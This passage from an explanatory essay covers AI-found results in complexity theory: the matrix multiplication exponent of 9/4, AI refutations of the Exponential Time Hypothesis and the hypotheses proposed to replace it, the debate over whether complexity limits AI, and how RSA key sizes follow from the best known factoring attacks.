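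$$A(P_1 - zP_2) + zA(P_2 - zP_3) = AP_1 - z^2AP_3.$$

The middle product cancels. If $A$ has two coefficients and each $P$ has one, $AP_1$ takes up the first two places of the result and $AP_3$ the next two, so we can read off both and then recover $AP_2$ by subtraction. This gives three products from two multiplications, but each multiplication is by a slightly longer polynomial, and the added length wipes out the gain.

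A longer chain, with $c$ multiplications, leaves a stretch of empty places between the first product and the last. Pass fills it with part of yet another product, multiplied by a tiny quantity $\varepsilon$ so that it doesn't disturb the rest. Now $c$ multiplications give $c+2$ products. If $A$ and all the $P$s have $L$ coefficients and $c = 3L$, the number of products is higher by a factor of $1+2/c$, while the encoded polynomials are longer only by a factor of $1+3/c$. Repeating this many times, in many variables and with the roles of inputs and output exchanged, gives every exponent above

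$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

At $c = 10$ this is about 2.367, which is lower than the August record. As $c$ grows, the two logarithms approach $3/c$ and $2/c$, so their ratio approaches $3/2$ and the whole expression approaches $9/4$.

The polynomials are not even necessary for beating the laser method. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, assign each tensor a value, which measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from it and never exceeds the tensor's cost. The new principle is that when the parts of a tensor share one of its three lists, their values add up once we raise each to the power $3/\omega$. They apply it to a tensor that Strassen used when he introduced the laser method. It consists of two overlapping matrix products, each worth $n^{\omega/3}$,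 and costs $n+1$. The two parts contribute $n$ each, so the whole is worth at least $(2n)^{\omega/3}$, and therefore

$$(2n)^{\omega/3} \le n+1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \omega \le \frac{3\log(n+1)}{\log(2n)}.$$

At $n=3$ this gives 2.32112, whereas Strassen got 2.48 from the same tensor. For forty years, theorists had a tensor that could beat every later record from the laser method, but they lacked the method for using it that way, which can be written in a few lines.

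OpenAI's original proof applied to complex numbers and showed that fast algorithms exist, but did not construct them. Mathematicians improved on both points within weeks. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm, as did Pass. Amanov and colleagues proved the bound over every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Doğan and colleagues independently proved the same result and checked their proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

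The model seems to have found each result without an enormous search. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's collection of machine-made mathematics, gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per selected result. The model received about 4,000 research questions, and the collection holds 375 series of results, so most questions probably led to nothing that OpenAI selected.

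### Bypassing a bound and refuting it

The new exponent of 2.25 is lower than 2.3078, but it doesn't contradict the 2015 theorem, which limits only one family of methods, the laser method with merging on Coppersmith–Winograd tensors. OpenAI's model found a derivation outside that family. A forecaster who had taken 2.3078 as a limit on what AI systems could achieve would have been wrong, even though the theorem is correct.

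Theorists also had a more general barrier, and it might have been expected to catch the new method. It measures what one loses by turning independent multiplications into a tensor and then turning the tensor back into independent multiplications. The more a tensor loses on the round trip, the worse the best bound one can get from it. Multiplying two polynomials with $a$ coefficients each takes $2a-1$ multiplications, and one can get at least $a$ back. According to Amanov and colleagues, the barrier for the tensors in the new proof is therefore at most

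$$2\,\frac{\log(2a-1)}{\log a},$$

which falls towards 2 as $a$ grows. Since everyone already knew that $\omega$ is at least 2, the barrier is no obstacle here.

On 22 October, less than a month after the new method appeared, Amanov and colleagues proved a barrier for it too. They listed the conversions in the proof and the rules for combining them, and constructed a function $F^\star$ that assigns a number to each tensor. It assigns $r$ to a set of $r$ independent multiplications and $n^{9/4}$ to the product of two $n \times n$ matrices. They then checked that none of these conversions or rules increases that number. Any combination of them that turns $r$ multiplications into an $n \times n$ matrix product therefore needs $r \ge n^{9/4}$, so no combination, however long, can prove a bound below $9/4$ on the exponent.

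At that point, 2.25 was the proved limit of the best known method, as 2.3078 had been in September. Amanov and colleagues pointed out that a new conversion could still lower the bound if it violated one of the inequalities that $F^\star$ satisfies. They also noted that $\omega$ would be exactly $9/4$ if $F^\star$ agreed with one of the functions that respect every valid conversion, listed or not, but they didn't know whether it did.

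### A limit on every method

On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that $\omega$ equals $9/4$ over every field. The main theorem is a lower bound on cost, and it covers methods that nobody has found. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how little came before it. The best earlier results showed only that the number of multiplications must be at least a constant times $n^2$, such as Markus Bläser's $2.5\,n^2$, and a constant has no effect on the exponent. The new theorem also gives a minimum for each size: for every $n \ge 2$, an arithmetic circuit needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. (For matrices with fewer than about 600 rows, Bläser's older bound is still the higher of the two.)

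The proof works by contradiction and uses a different problem, testing whether all the words in a list are different. OpenAI's model considered networks of small tensors that carry out this test, with each tensor involving at most three bits. Suppose some method of multiplying matrices beat $9/4$ by a fixed margin. The model showed how to use that method to shrink such a network repeatedly. But it had also proved that the network's size per bit of input must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the word length. Enough rounds of shrinking would take the network below this minimum, so the supposed method cannot exist.

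The number $9/4$ comes from geometry. The proof assigns each tensor a value that behaves like a distance between the locations of its shared indices. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, one for each pair of matrices, and they form a triangle. The critical arrangement, a tripod with three equal arms, yields exactly $9/4$.

OpenAI also formalised the theorem about the exponent in Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of that proof, which passed two checking programs. The audit also formalises a consequence for computers in general, that circuits of ordinary logic gates testing whether the words in a list are all different must grow faster than in proportion to the length of the list.

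Most experts had guessed that better methods would keep turning up until the exponent reached the obvious minimum, 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often told him, with extreme confidence, that $\omega = 2$. He had doubted it only because he saw no strong argument either way. He had also expected that proving any lower bound above 2 would be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. No system, even one far more capable than OpenAI's, will ever lower the exponent to 2.2, though that would have been a natural next step to expect in October, when one AI system had just lowered a record by more than anyone had in decades. The theorem also makes Alman's barrier redundant, because no method of any kind can get down to 2.16805.

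### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to all methods, but only within its model of the task. In this model, a method is an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and perhaps divisions that starts from the entries of the two matrices. The circuit can only operate on whole entries, not on their individual digits.

A computer can read the digits of a number, which lets it use fewer arithmetic operations than the bound allows. To compute $1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 4$ with one multiplication, pack 1 and 2 into 201, and pack 3 and 4, in the opposite order, into 304. Their product is 61,104, and its thousands and hundreds digits give the correct answer, 11. With enough space between the digits, the same trick works for $n$ pairs, so a whole matrix product needs only $n^2$ multiplications of very long numbers. The trick saves no real time, because each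 packed number has room for $n$ entries and takes correspondingly longer to multiply. But it shows that the number of arithmetic operations is not automatically a measure of running time. Applying the theorem to actual running times would require ruling out better tricks of this kind.

The circuit must also give the exact product for every pair of matrices, which is more than many uses need. Multiplying two diagonal matrices, which are zero everywhere except on the main diagonal, takes only $n$ multiplications. If a rough answer is enough, one can estimate each entry by adding a fixed-size random sample of the $n$ terms in its sum and scaling up the result. This takes about $n^2$ steps, but the error can be large where positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

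The exponent describes only how the number of multiplications grows with matrix size, and the theorem's minimum for a particular size can be far below what known recipes use. For $n = 1{,}024$, the minimum is about 3 million multiplications, while Strassen's recipe uses 282 million. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a recipe for $4 \times 4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's recipe applied twice, but the theorem's minimum is only 12. An AI system could therefore still speed up the matrix products that computers carry out, including those that make up most of the work of running AI models. The algorithms that approach $9/4$ won't provide that speedup, since the constants in their running time are too large. Pass calls his own "galactic" for this reason.

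The shape of the matrices matters too. Amanov and colleagues proved that multiplying an $n \times \sqrt{n}$ matrix by a $\sqrt{n} \times n$ matrix takes little more than $n^2$ steps, which is the size of the output, so matrices this thin avoid the extra quarter in the exponent. A bound on matrix multiplication also doesn't apply to every problem that people use it to solve. For example, one standard way to find out whether a network contains three points that are all connected to each other is to multiply a matrix by itself. That method now takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps, but nobody has shown that other methods must take as long.

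Checking a product is a related task with a known faster method. Suppose someone supplies three matrices and claims that $AB = C$. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed picking a random list $x$ of $n$ zeros and ones and comparing $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. This requires only three multiplications of a matrix by a list, each taking about $n^2$ steps. If the product is right, the two results always agree. If it is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Whatever the other entries of $x$ are, at most one of the two choices for $x_j$ can make the $i$-th entry of $Dx$ zero, so the check finds the error with probability at least one half. Over 20 independent rounds, a wrong product passes every check with probability less than one in a million.

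For $n = 1{,}024$, 20 rounds take at most about 63 million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes 1.07 billion. Since November, we have known that, for large enough matrices, any arithmetic circuit that computes the exact product needs more operations than Freivalds' method needs to check it. Before then, no one had ruled out a method that computes the product about as fast as Freivalds' check.

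## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: a limit that rested on failed attempts

For matrix multiplication, theorists now have a lower bound that covers every method. They have hardly any such bounds for problems in scheduling, planning or chip design, so for decades they took one problem that nobody could solve quickly, assumed that nobody ever would, and worked out which other problems would then be hard.

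The problem was 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on", and is obeyed if at least one of those switches is in its named position. (Theorists call the switches variables, the rules clauses and the whole list a formula.) Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts, about $10^{30}$ for 100 switches. The best method known before October 2026 needed about $1.307^n$ steps, which is far fewer but still grows by a constant factor with each added switch.

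In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. The strong version, SETH, concerns $k$-SAT, where a rule may name up to $k$ switches. Under SETH, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which $k$-SAT takes at least $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps, so once the rules are long enough, no algorithm does much better than trying every setting.

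### How one assumption became hundreds of lower bounds

The Independent Set problem is to decide whether a network contains $m$ points with no two of them linked. We can turn a 3-SAT formula with $m$ rules of three switches each into a network of $N = 3m$ points. For each rule, we draw three points, one for each way of satisfying it, and link them to each other. We also link any two points that need the same switch in opposite positions. A set of $m$ unlinked points must contain exactly one point per rule, and its points never conflict, so it describes a setting that obeys every rule. Any such setting also gives $m$ unlinked points.

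Now suppose that someone could solve Independent Set in $2^{\delta N}$ steps for every $\delta > 0$, however small. A formula can have many more rules than switches, but Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had found a way around this. For any $\eta > 0$, one can replace a formula with at most $2^{\eta n}$ formulas that have at most $Cn$ rules each, where $C$ depends only on $\eta$. Choose $\eta = \varepsilon/3$ and $\delta = \varepsilon/(9C)$. Each formula gives a network of at most $3Cn$ points, so apart from minor factors the total time is

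$$2^{\varepsilon n/3}\cdot 2^{\delta\cdot 3Cn} = 2^{2\varepsilon n/3},$$

which is less than ETH allows. So if ETH is true, Independent Set takes exponential time too.

Theorists derived hundreds of conditional lower bounds in this way. With SETH they could even explain why some fairly fast algorithms had stopped improving. For example, the standard algorithm for finding the smallest number of edits that turn one text of length $n$ into another takes about $n^2$ steps. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that an algorithm solving this problem in $n^{1.99}$ steps would refute SETH.

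These connections also gave people a reason to believe the hypotheses. A fast enough algorithm for Independent Set, or for any of the other problems, would have refuted ETH even if its discoverer had never thought about 3-SAT. So people could count decades of failure on many problems as evidence. But the failures were not independent, since researchers learn the same techniques, and a widely believed hypothesis probably discourages people from looking for counterexamples. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog (2026) published a post titled "When is it plausible that a result is optimal?" on 25 October 2026.

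### Two refutations in two days

The next day, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that one of the company's models had refuted ETH. A second refutation, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), appeared on 27 October. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) dates OpenAI's manuscript to 17 October.

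Both algorithms count the settings that obey every rule, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. For rules of any fixed length they take

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, where the $O$ stands for "at most a constant times". Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves a constant times $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. It therefore eventually drops below any $\varepsilon$ that ETH might have specified. Since this holds for every rule length, SETH is false too.

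Both companies verified their results in Lean. OpenAI also asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo described the first version they received as completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The group prepared a clearer version before the release. OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

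### Reading a count off a line

If 100 switches split into two groups of 50, and no rule involved switches from both groups, one could count the good settings for each group separately and multiply the two counts. That would take $2 \times 2^{50}$ attempts instead of $2^{100}$. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's manuscript considers a family of altered puzzles, some of which do split, and works back from them to the original.

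Dias and Lima explain the idea with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both rules. Four of them have switch 2 on, which satisfies both rules however the other two are set. If switch 2 is off, switches 1 and 3 must both be on, which gives the fifth. The puzzle can't be split into a separate puzzle for each rule, because both rules involve switch 2.

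The variables $x_1, x_2, x_3$ represent the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. A rule scores 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores for each setting and adding the products over all eight settings gives the number of settings that obey every rule. Each score can be written as a formula, such as $1-(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$ for the second rule, which also gives a value when an input is not 0 or 1. We then add a dial $T$ by replacing $x_2$ in the second rule's formula with the blend $(1-T)x_2 + Tx_3$.

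When switch 3 is on, the second rule scores 1 whatever the dial position. Three of the four settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule, which contributes 3. When switch 3 is off, the second rule's score is $(1-T)x_2$, so only the two settings with switch 2 on contribute, $1-T$ each. The total is

$$3 + 2(1-T) = 5 - 2T.$$

At $T=1$ the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The total is linear in $T$ with slope $-2$, so at $T=0$ it is $3 + 2 = 5$, which is the number of good settings for the original puzzle.

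For a large formula the line becomes a curve of high degree, and the algorithm needs its height, slope and further rates of change at many dial positions. Even in the small example, the slope takes a lot of computation because it depends on how the blend changes, which involves switches from both teams. A hard formula also never splits completely at any one position. The algorithm passes a few summaries between teams, such as how many switches in each team are on, and goes through every combination of summaries. OpenAI's model found a construction that keeps the computation for the teams, the summaries and the rates of change below $2^{\varepsilon n}$ at the same time, for every $\varepsilon$ once $n$ is large enough.

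Anthropic's algorithm, as described in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), turns the formula into a network of $K$ tables that share strings of bits, and merges them group by group. Each further level of merging squares the number of tables and divides the exponent per shared bit by about $\sqrt{2}$. Squaring $K$ doubles its logarithm, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$, which produces the square root in the running time. The gains are extremely slow because halving the exponent means going from $K$ tables to $K^4$.

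### How large a formula has to be

The running time contains an unstated constant, $C$. Even if $C$ were 1 (with natural logarithms), the exponent would drop below that of the old $1.307^n$ method only at about $10^{79}$ switches. Dias and Lima calculated that the general bound first beats trying every setting at about $10^{32}$ switches if $C$ is 2, $10^{126}$ if it is 3 and $10^{3517}$ if it is 10.

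They then traced the constants through the sharper of OpenAI's proofs. For formulas with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when switches and rules together number more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The algorithm could still be faster than the proof guarantees, but Szeider ruled that out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* by examining the algorithm's parameter choices. With fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ switches and rules, the algorithm tries every setting. The observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms, so no computer could ever store a formula large enough for the algorithm to do anything else.

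Majdoddin, working with Claude models, improved Anthropic's algorithm within three days of its publication, but it is still far from practical. For counting with as many rules as switches, the size at which it beats the best earlier methods fell from $2^{33{,}858}$ rules to about $2^{420}$. For 3-SAT formulas in general, that size is still around $2^{8{,}600{,}000{,}000}$ switches. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the earlier methods on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6{,}000}$ switches, however well anyone tunes it. This barrier is like those for the laser method, and a different construction might avoid it.

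Programmers who tested this kind of algorithm on formulas with a thousand or a million switches would have seen no advantage over exhaustive search, even though the algorithm refutes ETH. So failure at every size that people can run, which had counted as evidence for ETH, was compatible with ETH being false.

### What theorists assume now

Some of the lower bounds that depended on ETH and SETH are now false, while others have only lost their support. The bound for Independent Set is false because one can write that problem as a 3-SAT formula, with one switch per point, a rule for each link and a few extra switches per point to do the counting, and then run the new algorithms on it. The bound for comparing two texts has only lost its support. Backurs and Indyk derived it through Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of finding one vector from each of two lists such that the two have no 1 in the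 same place. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the new algorithms are not known to speed up that problem, so theorists can still assume directly that it is hard.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the MIT Hardness Group, proposes a more general replacement for ETH. The replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), is a 1990 conjecture by Stearns and Hunt that, for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm decides satisfiability for inputs of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of switches $n$ in place of $L$. The new algorithms reduce the exponent from $n$ to roughly $n/\sqrt{\log n}$, but refuting SH would take an exponent such as $n^{0.99}$, which is smaller still for large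 enough $n$.

Most old bounds survive this change with a slightly smaller exponent. Let $s$ be the number of switches plus rules. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into another problem of size about $s^b$, SH rules out solving that problem in $2^{L^{1/b-\varepsilon}}$ steps. Two rows from the group's table of results show the difference:

| Problem with $n$ points | Size after reduction | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH |
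|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Set | proportional to $s$ | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossings | proportional to $s^2$ | $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |

Here $o(n)$ means anything that grows more slowly than $n$. The reduction in the second row has to replace each crossing between two links with extra points, and $s$ links can cross about $s^2$ times.

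SH is too coarse to preserve logarithmic factors in the exponent. Suppose a network has $k$ rows of $k$ points, and the task is to pick one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. There are $k^k = 2^{k\log k}$ choices, and ETH ruled out any real improvement in that exponent. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes $2^k$ steps. Szeider has proposed assuming the old bound for this problem as a hypothesis of its own.

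*Running-Time Lower Bounds under $FPT \neq W[1]$* (Molter, 2026) recovers many ETH bounds from another assumption, $\mathrm{FPT} \neq \mathrm{W}[1]$. It concerns finding $k$ mutually linked points in a network of $n$. Trying every group of $k$ points takes about $n^k$ steps, and the assumption is that no algorithm can solve the problem in only $F(k)\,n^c$ steps, for any constant $c$ and computable function $F$.

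Molter's reductions use the fact that $\log_2 n$ bits can name any one of $n$ points. They turn the search into another problem whose difficulty depends on a number $p$, which is at most $g(k)\log_2 n$ for some function $g$. If that problem had an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $p$, the exponent would be at most $p/g(k)$ for large enough $p$, and therefore at most $\log_2 n$. The algorithm would then take at most $2^{\log_2 n} = n$ steps, apart from a factor that is a fixed power of the input size. For smaller $p$, the time would depend only on $k$, provided that one can compute where "large enough" begins. In both cases, the search would be fast enough to contradict the assumption. Molter proves seven new bounds this way, and six match the old ETH exponents, subject to the same computability condition.

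These replacements are still hypotheses, and several related ones have been refuted. In October Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the conjecture that finding three of $n$ numbers that add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps. Their algorithm takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps, which for a million numbers saves about 1 per cent, ignoring constants. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reports that two conjectures about finding groups of linked points have also been refuted. Brunner and colleagues end with a "line of succession" of weaker hypotheses in case SH proves false too.

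Proofs that need no hypothesis exist mainly for restricted kinds of computation. Chukhin considers circuits with a fixed number of layers and proves that finding $k$ mutually linked points takes roughly $n^{k/4}$ gates, if $k$ grows slowly with $n$. An ordinary program corresponds to a circuit with many more layers, so the theorem doesn't limit it. For circuits of any depth, Chukhin could report no proof that any problem in NP (problems whose solutions are easy to check) needs more gates than some fixed multiple of its input length. The November work on matrix multiplication supplied such a proof for testing whether all the words in a list are different, but the bound is far below exponential.

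It is also still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with easily checked solutions has a polynomial-time algorithm. 许 describes the refutation of ETH as an important step towards an answer, but the new bound is still far from polynomial. With a million switches, an algorithm taking $n^{10}$ steps would need about $2^{199}$ steps, while the new bound, even with $C=1$, allows about $2^{706{,}000}$.

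### Does complexity limit what AI can do?

Well before anyone refuted ETH, people had used computational complexity to argue that AI will change little. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument from essays by Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. According to this argument, most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent, such as planning, routing and proving theorems, belong to classes like that of 3-SAT, where the work grows steeply with the size of the problem. Even the best agent will therefore handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gain only slightly from doing so, and the long-term effects will be small.

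The arithmetic behind this can look compelling. For someone who tries every setting, a computer a thousand times as fast adds only ten switches. Naam applied similar reasoning to AI research itself. If a mind twice as capable takes four times as much work to design, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it can design one only 1.4 times as capable as the team, about 70 per cent of its own level. (Gwern points out that the AI could simply copy itself and get 100 per cent.)

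Gwern replies that the theorems concern exact answers to the worst cases of fully general problems, while an agent can often make do with less:

- **Approximation.** By 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.
- **Typical cases.** Programs for SAT routinely solve formulas from planning and computer security, including one with 1.12 million switches and 108 million rules.
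- **Changing the problem.** A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow barcodes on the floor.

He also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. He estimates from chess ratings that the program Komodo would have won about 94 per cent of single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A slight edge on each decision can also add up in business or war.

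The history of ETH supports much of this. The hypothesis never gave a value for $\varepsilon$, so it could not by itself rule out solving any particular formula. If $\varepsilon$ had been 0.001, a formula with 10,000 switches might have taken only about a thousand steps. SAT programs were solving formulas with a million switches while nearly everyone believed ETH, and its refutation has not made them any faster. Gwern had listed the chance that a widely believed conjecture is false among his ways around complexity, but he ranked it the least important in practice, which has been right for 3-SAT so far.

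The case also gives the other side some support. A prediction in September that no AI system would find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT was wrong within weeks, but the new algorithms have not refuted the prediction that AI systems would still be unable to solve the hardest formulas with a few thousand switches. Approximation also has limits. If every rule names three different switches, a random setting obeys seven eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even when some setting obeys all the rules, so no fast algorithm can guarantee it unless P equals NP.

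Gwern says that any one of his objections destroys the argument. That is true of the argument that AI will have only small effects, because that argument depends on all its premises, but it doesn't follow that an AI system can get around every hard problem. Each of the three ways out listed above requires some freedom, either to accept a rough answer, to face mostly easy cases or to choose a different task. An AI system has none of these freedoms when it needs the exact answer to a problem that someone has deliberately made hard, such as breaking a well-designed cipher.

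## Encryption: key sizes set by the best known attack

Nobody has proved that the ciphers protecting most internet traffic are hard to break. Over almost fifty years, cryptographers have developed ways to work with bounds that may fail.

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, is the standard example. Each user publishes a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with $N$, but decrypting it takes a private key that the user computes from the primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product. Anyone who found such a method could read the user's messages and forge the user's digital signature.

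Engineers choose the length of $N$ using a measure called security strength. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a cipher a strength of $s$ bits if breaking it takes about $2^s$ operations, estimated from the best known attack. A 1,024-bit RSA key, which has about 309 decimal digits, gets at most 80 bits of strength. A 2,048-bit key gets 112 and a 3,072-bit key gets 128. So doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about $2^{32}$, or 4 billion. AES, a cipher in which both sides share one secret key, gets 128 bits of strength from a 128-bit key, because nobody knows an attack much faster than trying every key. RSA needs longer keys because the known ways of factoring are far faster than trying every divisor.

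Security strength is therefore a method-specific bound. The best known attack would need about $2^{112}$ operations to break a 2,048-bit key, but nobody has shown that every possible attack would need at least that many.

### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in *Scientific American* and printed a challenge from its inventors, a message encrypted with a 129-digit number now called RSA-129. He reported co-inventor Ron Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers of the day. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors, after about 600 volunteers had run the calculation on some 1,600 machines for eight months.

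The work came to about 5,000 MIPS-years, meaning that a computer executing a million instructions per second would have needed 5,000 years. If Rivest's estimate assumed such a computer, better methods account for a factor of

$$\frac{4\times10^{16}}{5{,}000} = 8\times10^{12},$$

and more and faster computers, which squeezed 5,000 years into eight months, account for a factor of 7,500. On this reckoning, methods contributed about 13 of the 17 powers of ten. The fastest machines of 1977 were well above a million instructions per second, which makes the computers' share smaller still.

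But a factoring method that already existed in 1977 accounts for most of those 13 powers of ten. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's February 1978 paper on RSA listed this faster method, which Richard Schroeppel had devised but not published. By the paper's formula, RSA-129 would take about $6 \times 10^{17}$ steps, or 19,000 years at the assumed rate of a million steps per second. That is fairly close to the 5,000 that the volunteers needed. The 1977 estimate was therefore too high by a factor of about two trillion even for the methods that existed then.

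The same paper recommended 200-digit numbers to leave "a margin of safety against future developments". Nobody publicly factored a 200-digit RSA number until 2005.

### Two sieves

The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981. It searches for two squares whose difference is a multiple of $N$. For example, when $N = 1{,}649$, dividing $41^2$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing $43^2$ leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is $6{,}400 = 80^2$. Since dividing $41 \times 43$ by 1,649 leaves 114, the squares $114^2$ and $80^2$ must differ by a multiple of 1,649. That difference equals $(114-80)(114+80) = 34 \times 194$, and 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which is $17 \times 97$.

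For large $N$, the slow part is finding enough remainders that break up into small primes, since only those are easy to combine into squares. Smaller remainders break up more often. The number field sieve, a later method, works partly in number systems larger than the whole numbers, where it can find smaller ones. Leaving out correction terms, the running times are

$$\text{quadratic sieve: } \exp\left(\sqrt{\ln N\,\ln\ln N}\right)$$

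$$\text{number field sieve: } \exp\left(\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right),$$

the second of which Thomé (2022), in *CSE291-14*, gives in lecture notes on the method. For RSA-129 the two formulas nearly agree, at about $6 \times 10^{17}$ and $5 \times 10^{17}$ steps. For a 2,048-bit key they give $2^{146}$ and $2^{117}$, so the newer method needs about 800 million times fewer steps. (NIST's 112 is a little lower than 117 because the formula is only approximate at any particular size.) In practice the quadratic sieve is the better choice only up to about 300 to 350 bits, according to *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026).

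Until recently the second formula was unproved. In November 2026 Cogentic, a Google system of AI agents, proved that an algorithm can factor every whole number in a time that grows like the number field sieve's. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the best earlier proof, from 1992, only reached the running time of the slower quadratic sieve. The new theorem guarantees attackers a maximum amount of work for factoring, whereas people who rely on RSA would want a guaranteed minimum. Recommended key lengths stay the same because, as BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) explains, the proof does not make factoring any faster.

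AI has also helped people run the known method better. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and factored an 896-bit RSA number in ten days. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that this set a record 16 days after the previous one. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, estimates that the work took about 30 GPU-years. By the formula, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take 35 billion times as much work, or about a trillion GPU-years.

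### Attacks that longer keys cannot absorb

When better sieves weaken RSA, users can restore its strength with longer keys. This doesn't work against an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994, which runs on a quantum computer. To factor a number $N$, it takes successive powers of another number, divides each by $N$, and finds how many powers it takes for the remainders to start repeating. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits in $N$. A 2,048-bit key would take a few billion steps on an error-free machine, compared with about $2^{117}$ for the number field sieve. Doubling the key length multiplies both the attacker's work and the user's decryption work by about eight.

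The estimates for the sieves were correct for ordinary computers, but Shor's algorithm uses a different model of computing. Nobody has built a quantum computer big enough for this attack, but estimates of the size required also depend on known methods. In 2019 Google researchers estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million error-prone qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. They later cut the estimate to 1 million qubits running for a week by improving the algorithm and the error correction. Existing machines had 100 to 1,000 qubits, according to daily.dev.

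A break can also come from old mathematics. SIKE, a cipher designed to resist quantum computers, was built on an idea that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in July 2022, while it was still a candidate in NIST's competition for new standards. They recovered the key of its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST's target was for that version to be as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. Their attack centered on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Jao said afterwards that cryptographers do not understand much of the deep mathematics already in print. Longer SIKE keys would not have helped much, because the attack's running time grows only moderately with key length.

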